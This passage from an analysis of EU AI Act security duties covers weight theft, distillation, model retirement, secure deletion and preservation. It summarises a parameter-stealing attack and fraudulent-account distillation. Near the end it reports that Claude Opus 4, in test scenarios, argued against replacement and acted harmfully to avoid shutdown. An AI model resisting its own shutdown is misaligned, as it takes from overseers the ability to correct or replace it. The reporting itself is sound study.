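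For a signatory, stolen weights are a clearer case than the wiki because the Code names them and sets a deadline for reporting. A non-signatory such as Meta or DeepSeek could argue that a theft is not a serious incident until somebody uses the model to cause harm. A report at that point would be of little use to the AI Office, which could have warned likely targets if it had known earlier.

### Copying a model through its answers

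A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without access to its weights through unauthorised distillation. The rival needs only the model's answers to many questions in the areas it cares about.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of the prompts attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for teaching another model to reason. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

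The Code's output limits, whose stated purpose is to reduce the risk of "model parameter exfiltration", would have done little against this. At 2 kilobytes each, 16 million answers come to 32 GB, less than 2% of the 2 TB that a trillion weights take up. Per-user limits don't help much either, because the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary customer could easily reach.

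Attackers can sometimes recover weights from a model's answers. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. That layer is a table of weights that turns d internal numbers into a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens the model can produce. Each list of scores is a combination of the same d columns of the table, so an attacker with somewhat more than d lists can use standard algebra to work out d and the table, up to a transformation that mixes the columns. For a model with d = 16,384 and 100,000 possible tokens, the table would have 1.6 billion weights, or 0.16% of a trillion-weight model. The attack needs detailed information about the scores, so a provider can block it by withholding that information or adding noise. The Code's output limits address this risk of parameter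 exfiltration through an interface.

Ordinary distillation does not fit the Code's definition of exfiltration, because the model's answers are neither weights nor kept in secure storage. It therefore does not by itself trigger the five-day reporting deadline. The Act is more open to interpretation, because Recital 115 mentions "model theft" without defining it, and security researchers have long used "model stealing" for attacks that copy a model through its outputs. The recital also lists unauthorised access, which could describe 24,000 accounts opened under false pretences.

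Treating the training of a rival model on a model's answers as theft of that model would stretch the security duty a long way. The rival gets an imitation of some of the model's skills, but the provider still has the only copy of the weights. A provider cannot let customers read answers while making it impossible to train on them, so if the duty covered this, hardly any company that sells access to a model could comply.

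Distillation is dangerous because it can spread dangerous skills to models with weaker safeguards. The duty to reduce systemic risks in Article 55(1)(b) covers this risk more naturally. The Code's examples of monitoring after launch include collecting information on breaches of a model's use restrictions. Providers can also check who opens accounts, look for thousands of accounts that ask similar questions, and show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text.

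## Retiring a model and deleting its weights

Most closed models leave the market when the company stops offering them, without anyone having published or stolen their weights. Anthropic retired eight Claude models between January and early December 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. It had sold one of them, Claude Opus 4.1, for exactly a year. Under the Code, most of the security work continues after retirement for as long as the company keeps the weights.

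### What retirement ends

People use "retirement" loosely for three events:

- The company withdraws the model from sale.
- Everyone stops using it, including the company's own staff.
- The company destroys every copy of the weights.

A company may delete a model's weights years after retiring the model, or never. In the European Commission's text of the Code, post-market monitoring ends when the company withdraws the model from the market. If the company never publishes the weights, security mitigations continue until it has "securely deleted" them. No commitment ends just because people stop using the model. The duty to track and report serious incidents covers the entire lifecycle, so it also continues after withdrawal. A withdrawn model can still cause incidents if, for example, the company uses it internally to grade the answers of newer models.

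A model can remain on the market after its developer calls it retired. Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of its chat service can still use the model, and developers can request access. A systemic-risk model that remained available in this way would still be on the market and need monitoring. Partners can also keep selling access to a model after its developer stops offering it directly. Amazon Bedrock, for instance, sets its own retirement dates for Claude models.

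The European Commission's Guidelines don't specify when a model's lifecycle ends. They include use in the lifecycle but don't mention storage, so a company could argue that its cybersecurity duty ends when people stop using the model. This argument is weak, because a thief can run a stolen model as easily whether it was in storage or in service. The company could also put the model back on sale within days, and it would be odd for the duty to end and restart each time.

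A company must therefore keep securing a closed model in storage unless it publishes the weights or the model is no longer classified as a systemic-risk model. A signatory may be able to stop following Commitment 6 once a stronger open model appears, but the Act's cybersecurity duty still applies.

A model is easier to protect once it is retired and in storage. It no longer has to be readable in the memory of many machines, as it was while on sale, and can be kept encrypted on disconnected drives in a locked room. The six-monthly access reviews then cover a few key holders instead of hundreds of engineers.

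### What counts as secure deletion

The Code doesn't define "securely deleted". Ordinary deletion is not enough, because it often removes only the record of where a file is stored and leaves the contents on the drive.

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes the usual reference on the subject and revised it in 2025. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, distinguish three methods in their July draft:

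| Method | How it works | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites the storage that a user can reach, or resets the device | Stops someone with ordinary software |
| Purge | Uses the drive's own erase commands, or destroys the encryption key | Stops an advanced laboratory; the drive may be reusable |
| Destroy | Melts, burns or otherwise ruins the drive | Stops an advanced laboratory; the drive is unusable |

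A company can work out which method it needs from its Security Goal. The outside attackers that the Code describes can spend up to EUR 1 million, enough to have a laboratory examine discarded drives, so clearing is inadequate. Clearing is also unreliable on flash drives, because a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage may let its user reach only 900 GB, and old data can survive in the rest. Chandramouli and Hibbard also advise against the old practice of overwriting a drive many times, and warn that shooting a hole through it may leave parts readable.

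The most practical way to delete files as large as model weights is cryptographic erasure, which means destroying the key needed to decrypt them. For a trillion-weight model, the company then has to erase a 32-byte key instead of 2 TB of weights. This may be the only option in cloud storage, because the customer can't access the physical drives. Google Cloud has relied on it entirely to sanitise its drives since November 2025, according to Infosec Institute's *Cloud data sanitization best practices for secure storage*.

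Cryptographic erasure works only if the company encrypted the weights before storing them. It does not erase a checkpoint that a server saved unencrypted to its local disk, so the company has to purge or destroy that disk.

The company also has to destroy every copy of the key, including backups. *Storage Sanitization Recent Evolution* (Suhler, 2024) points out that this is hard to prove. Inspecting the drive afterwards may not help, because erasing the key can disrupt the drive's error correction and make every read fail. The final version of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from September 2025, clarifies when a company may rely on keys that it manages outside the drive or that someone else manages for it.

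### A deletion procedure

The Code and the NIST guidance together suggest the following steps:

1. Check that no court order or unresolved incident requires the company to keep the weights, and stop any automatic jobs that copy them.
2. List every copy. The registry of copies is the starting point, but the company should also search backups, cloud replicas and crash files, and ask partners, evaluators and customers in writing.
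3. Destroy the keys, then purge or destroy every drive that ever held readable weights.
4. Verify that each operation finished without errors. Then have someone decide whether the method was good enough for data this sensitive, which NIST calls validation. A drive can complete the wrong procedure perfectly.
5. Record each drive's serial number, the method and tool, the date, and who did and checked the work.

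Suppose a company retires a trillion-weight model and its search turns up 43 copies:

| Copies | Number | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights on the clusters that served customers | 3 | Destroys the keys and restarts the machines to empty their memory |
| 12 full checkpoints, each with a backup | 24 | Destroys the keys and purges the servers' local disks |
| Four variants, one of them safeguard-free, each with a backup | 8 | Destroys the keys and deletes any adapters |
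| Replicas at a cloud partner | 2 | Destroys the key and gets written confirmation that the partner has no copy of it |
| Machines at customers' sites with no outside connection | 5 | Collects the machines, because their keys are on site |
| A sealed machine at an outside evaluator | 1 | Collects it, even though its key has expired |

There is also a 44th copy. An engineer once compressed the model to 4 bits to test it on cheaper chips and left the unencrypted 0.5 TB file on a test server that isn't in the registry. Destroying the keys has no effect on this file. It is a working copy of the model, so the company hasn't deleted the weights and Commitment 6 still applies. But the company thinks it has finished, so it closes the registry, switches off the alerts and, two years later, sells the server. The forgotten copy then has less protection than it had before the company destroyed the keys.

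This kind of mistake is easy to make. If the company had an independent 99% chance of dealing properly with each of the 43 known copies, it would have only about a 65% chance of dealing properly with all of them. It is more reliable to make fewer copies and to delete old checkpoints during training, while the people who made them are still around. For a while after the deletion, the company should keep searching its storage for large unexplained files.

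The commitment should end when the company has destroyed all the copies that it or its partners control. A company can't delete a copy that a thief has taken, so if the commitment lasted until every copy was destroyed, a single theft would make it permanent.

### Whether descendants keep a model alive

Companies often retire one version of a model and keep others that came from the same pre-training run. In the Commission's view, these are all one model. Read literally, this means a company hasn't deleted the model until it has deleted all of its own fine-tuned, merged and distilled versions. It makes more sense to end the duty for each version separately, as with publication. A company that destroys its version without safeguards then no longer has to guard that version, but must still guard the rest.

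But a version isn't really gone if someone can rebuild it from the files that remain. Suppose a company averages the weights of versions A and B to make a merged model M:

M = (A + B) / 2, so A = 2M − B

If the company deletes A but keeps M and B, anyone with both files can recover A by subtraction, apart from small rounding errors. The company has to delete one of the other two as well, or protect them as carefully as it protected A. Similarly, deleting the 16-bit original achieves little if a 4-bit copy survives.

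If a distilled student model started from random weights, nobody can calculate the teacher's weights from the student's. The provider can therefore keep the student and still delete the teacher, though the student may need protection for its own abilities.

### Reasons to keep the weights

Cloud archives charge roughly a dollar a month per terabyte, so storing a retired model costs almost nothing compared with training it, and there are good reasons to keep it.

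The Code itself gives providers a reason to keep a retired model's weights. It requires them to use up-to-date benchmarks when they compare a new model with an older reference model, and they can't run those benchmarks on a model whose weights have been deleted. Investigators may also want to rerun the inputs that led to an incident, and outside researchers may want to compare old models with new ones.

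Courts can require a company to keep or destroy data. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in copyright cases brought by The New York Times and others. A court could similarly order a company to preserve weights. The New York Times had also asked for models trained on its articles to be destroyed. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent.

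Users get attached to models too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) cites users' wishes, research and two further reasons. One is that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its replacement and, when it had no other options, took harmful actions to avoid being shut down. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement will make such behaviour less likely. The other is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic considers possible but speculative. It therefore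 interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, without promising to act on them.

Some critics think preserving the weights doesn't go far enough. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, objects to withdrawing models from service at all, and presents evidence that older Claude models in particular are strongly averse to it. Keeping the weights doesn't answer that objection, but it lets Anthropic bring a model back. The company acted on some of Opus 3's preferences, for example by giving it a place to publish essays, but has not promised to do the same for other models. In December 2026, its page on retired models still included the promise to preserve weights.

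A signatory that makes such a promise can't end its security commitment by deleting the weights. Anthropic will have to protect its retired models for as long as the company exists, unless another end point or exemption applies. But in its promise, the company didn't mention intermediate checkpoints or test versions without safeguards. It can still delete any of these that weren't in significant internal use, and probably should once it no longer needs them for testing.

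Other developers have been less formal. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive for historians. xAI has instead published the weights of older models, including Grok 2.5 in August 2025. A signatory that publishes a model's weights ends its security commitment for the published version without deleting anything.

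### Records that outlast the weights

A company must still keep records after it deletes a model's weights. Signatories must keep documentation of the model's architecture, evaluations, safety mitigations and integration into AI systems for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. They must keep information on serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later. The Act separately requires a non-EU provider's representative to keep the technical documentation for ten years.

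Suppose a company launches a model on 1 March 2027, has a serious incident on 10 April 2028, writes its last document about the incident on 20 August 2028 and deletes the weights that autumn. It must keep the incident records until at least 20 August 2033 and the model documentation until at least 1 March 2037.

If all versions count as one model, the ten-year record-keeping period could run from the launch of the first. A company that released its newest version four years later could then discard that version's records after only six years. Counting from the last launch would be safer. The Code sets no retention period for proof of deletion, but a company should keep that proof indefinitely because it may be the only evidence that the security commitment has ended.

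### Keeping weights for decades

Nobody can promise that a cipher will remain secure for thirty years. A company that still has the key can re-encrypt an archived model with a stronger method, but it can't re-encrypt a copy that someone stole years earlier. Cryptographic erasure is also vulnerable if the cipher is broken, because it destroys the key but leaves the encrypted file on the drive. For the most dangerous versions of a model, a company should destroy the key and then purge or destroy the drives.

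A company that archives a model needs staff who know which key opens which file, and which software and chips can run a model from ten years ago, but those staff will eventually leave. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up whose Inflection-2 model had taken about 10^25 operations to train. A company in that position may still have its weights, but few people who know where all the copies are. If it loses the only key, it has accidentally deleted the model, which satisfies the security duty but breaks any promise to preserve the model.

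Secret sharing, a method from 1979, reduces both dangers. The company splits the key into, say, five shares, any three of which can rebuild it, and gives them to different people. If two shares are lost, the company can still rebuild the key, and a thief who gets two learns nothing about it. The company can then keep several encrypted copies of the weights in different places to guard against fire or disk failure, with little added risk of theft.

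### When the provider is sold or fails

If another company buys the provider's shares, the provider still exists and still has the duty. If a company buys only the weights, it is less clear who has the duty. A buyer that only stores the weights has neither developed the model nor placed it on the market, so it doesn't fit the Act's definition of a provider. Even if the buyer sells the model, it can argue that the model was first placed on the market years ago. The seller still fits the definition but may no longer have the weights.

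A regulator would probably treat a buyer that sells the model under its own name as the provider, because otherwise any company could avoid the duty by selling the files to an affiliate. If the buyer only stores the weights, its duty may have to come from the sale contract. The seller can reasonably be expected to choose a buyer that can protect the weights, to put security terms in the contract, and to delete its own copies.

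Insolvency is worse, because the security staff may leave just as the administrator starts showing the weights, possibly the company's most valuable asset, to bidders. The cloud provider may also close the account over unpaid bills, and a fine based on turnover does little to deter a company with no turnover. The Code covers none of this, and Anthropic has promised to preserve weights only for as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests arranging for others to take over the weights and keep them until it is safe to release them.

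A provider could give shares of the key to an outside trustee, with instructions to transfer the weights to a named custodian or, if none is available, to destroy the key. Destroying the key costs almost nothing, so it is possible even if the provider has run out of money. But creditors might object to destroying a valuable asset, so the provider should settle this in its loan agreements while it is still solvent.

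### A security duty with an end date

By contrast, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires manufacturers to deal with security flaws for a set support period. It covers products such as routers and office software, and most of its obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Under the text adopted in 2024, the support period is normally at least five years, or the product's expected time in use if that is shorter. The manufacturer must tell buyers the month and year in which support ends, and must keep each security update available for at least ten years or the rest of the support period, whichever is longer.

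A fixed end date works for these products because the duty protects their users, who know when updates will stop and can replace the product before then. It would not work well for secret weights, because one model could still be dangerous if stolen after five years, while another may be obsolete after two. Deletion is a more sensible end point because deleted weights can no longer be stolen.

A support period would be useful for published weights. A provider could announce how long it will check the official files, sign new versions and respond to reports of tampering, so that users such as hospitals know when they will have to rely on their own checks.

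If a manufacturer is about to shut down and will therefore be unable to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, the Act also requires it to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. A similar rule for AI providers would let the AI Office ask what will happen to the weights while the company still has staff who can answer.
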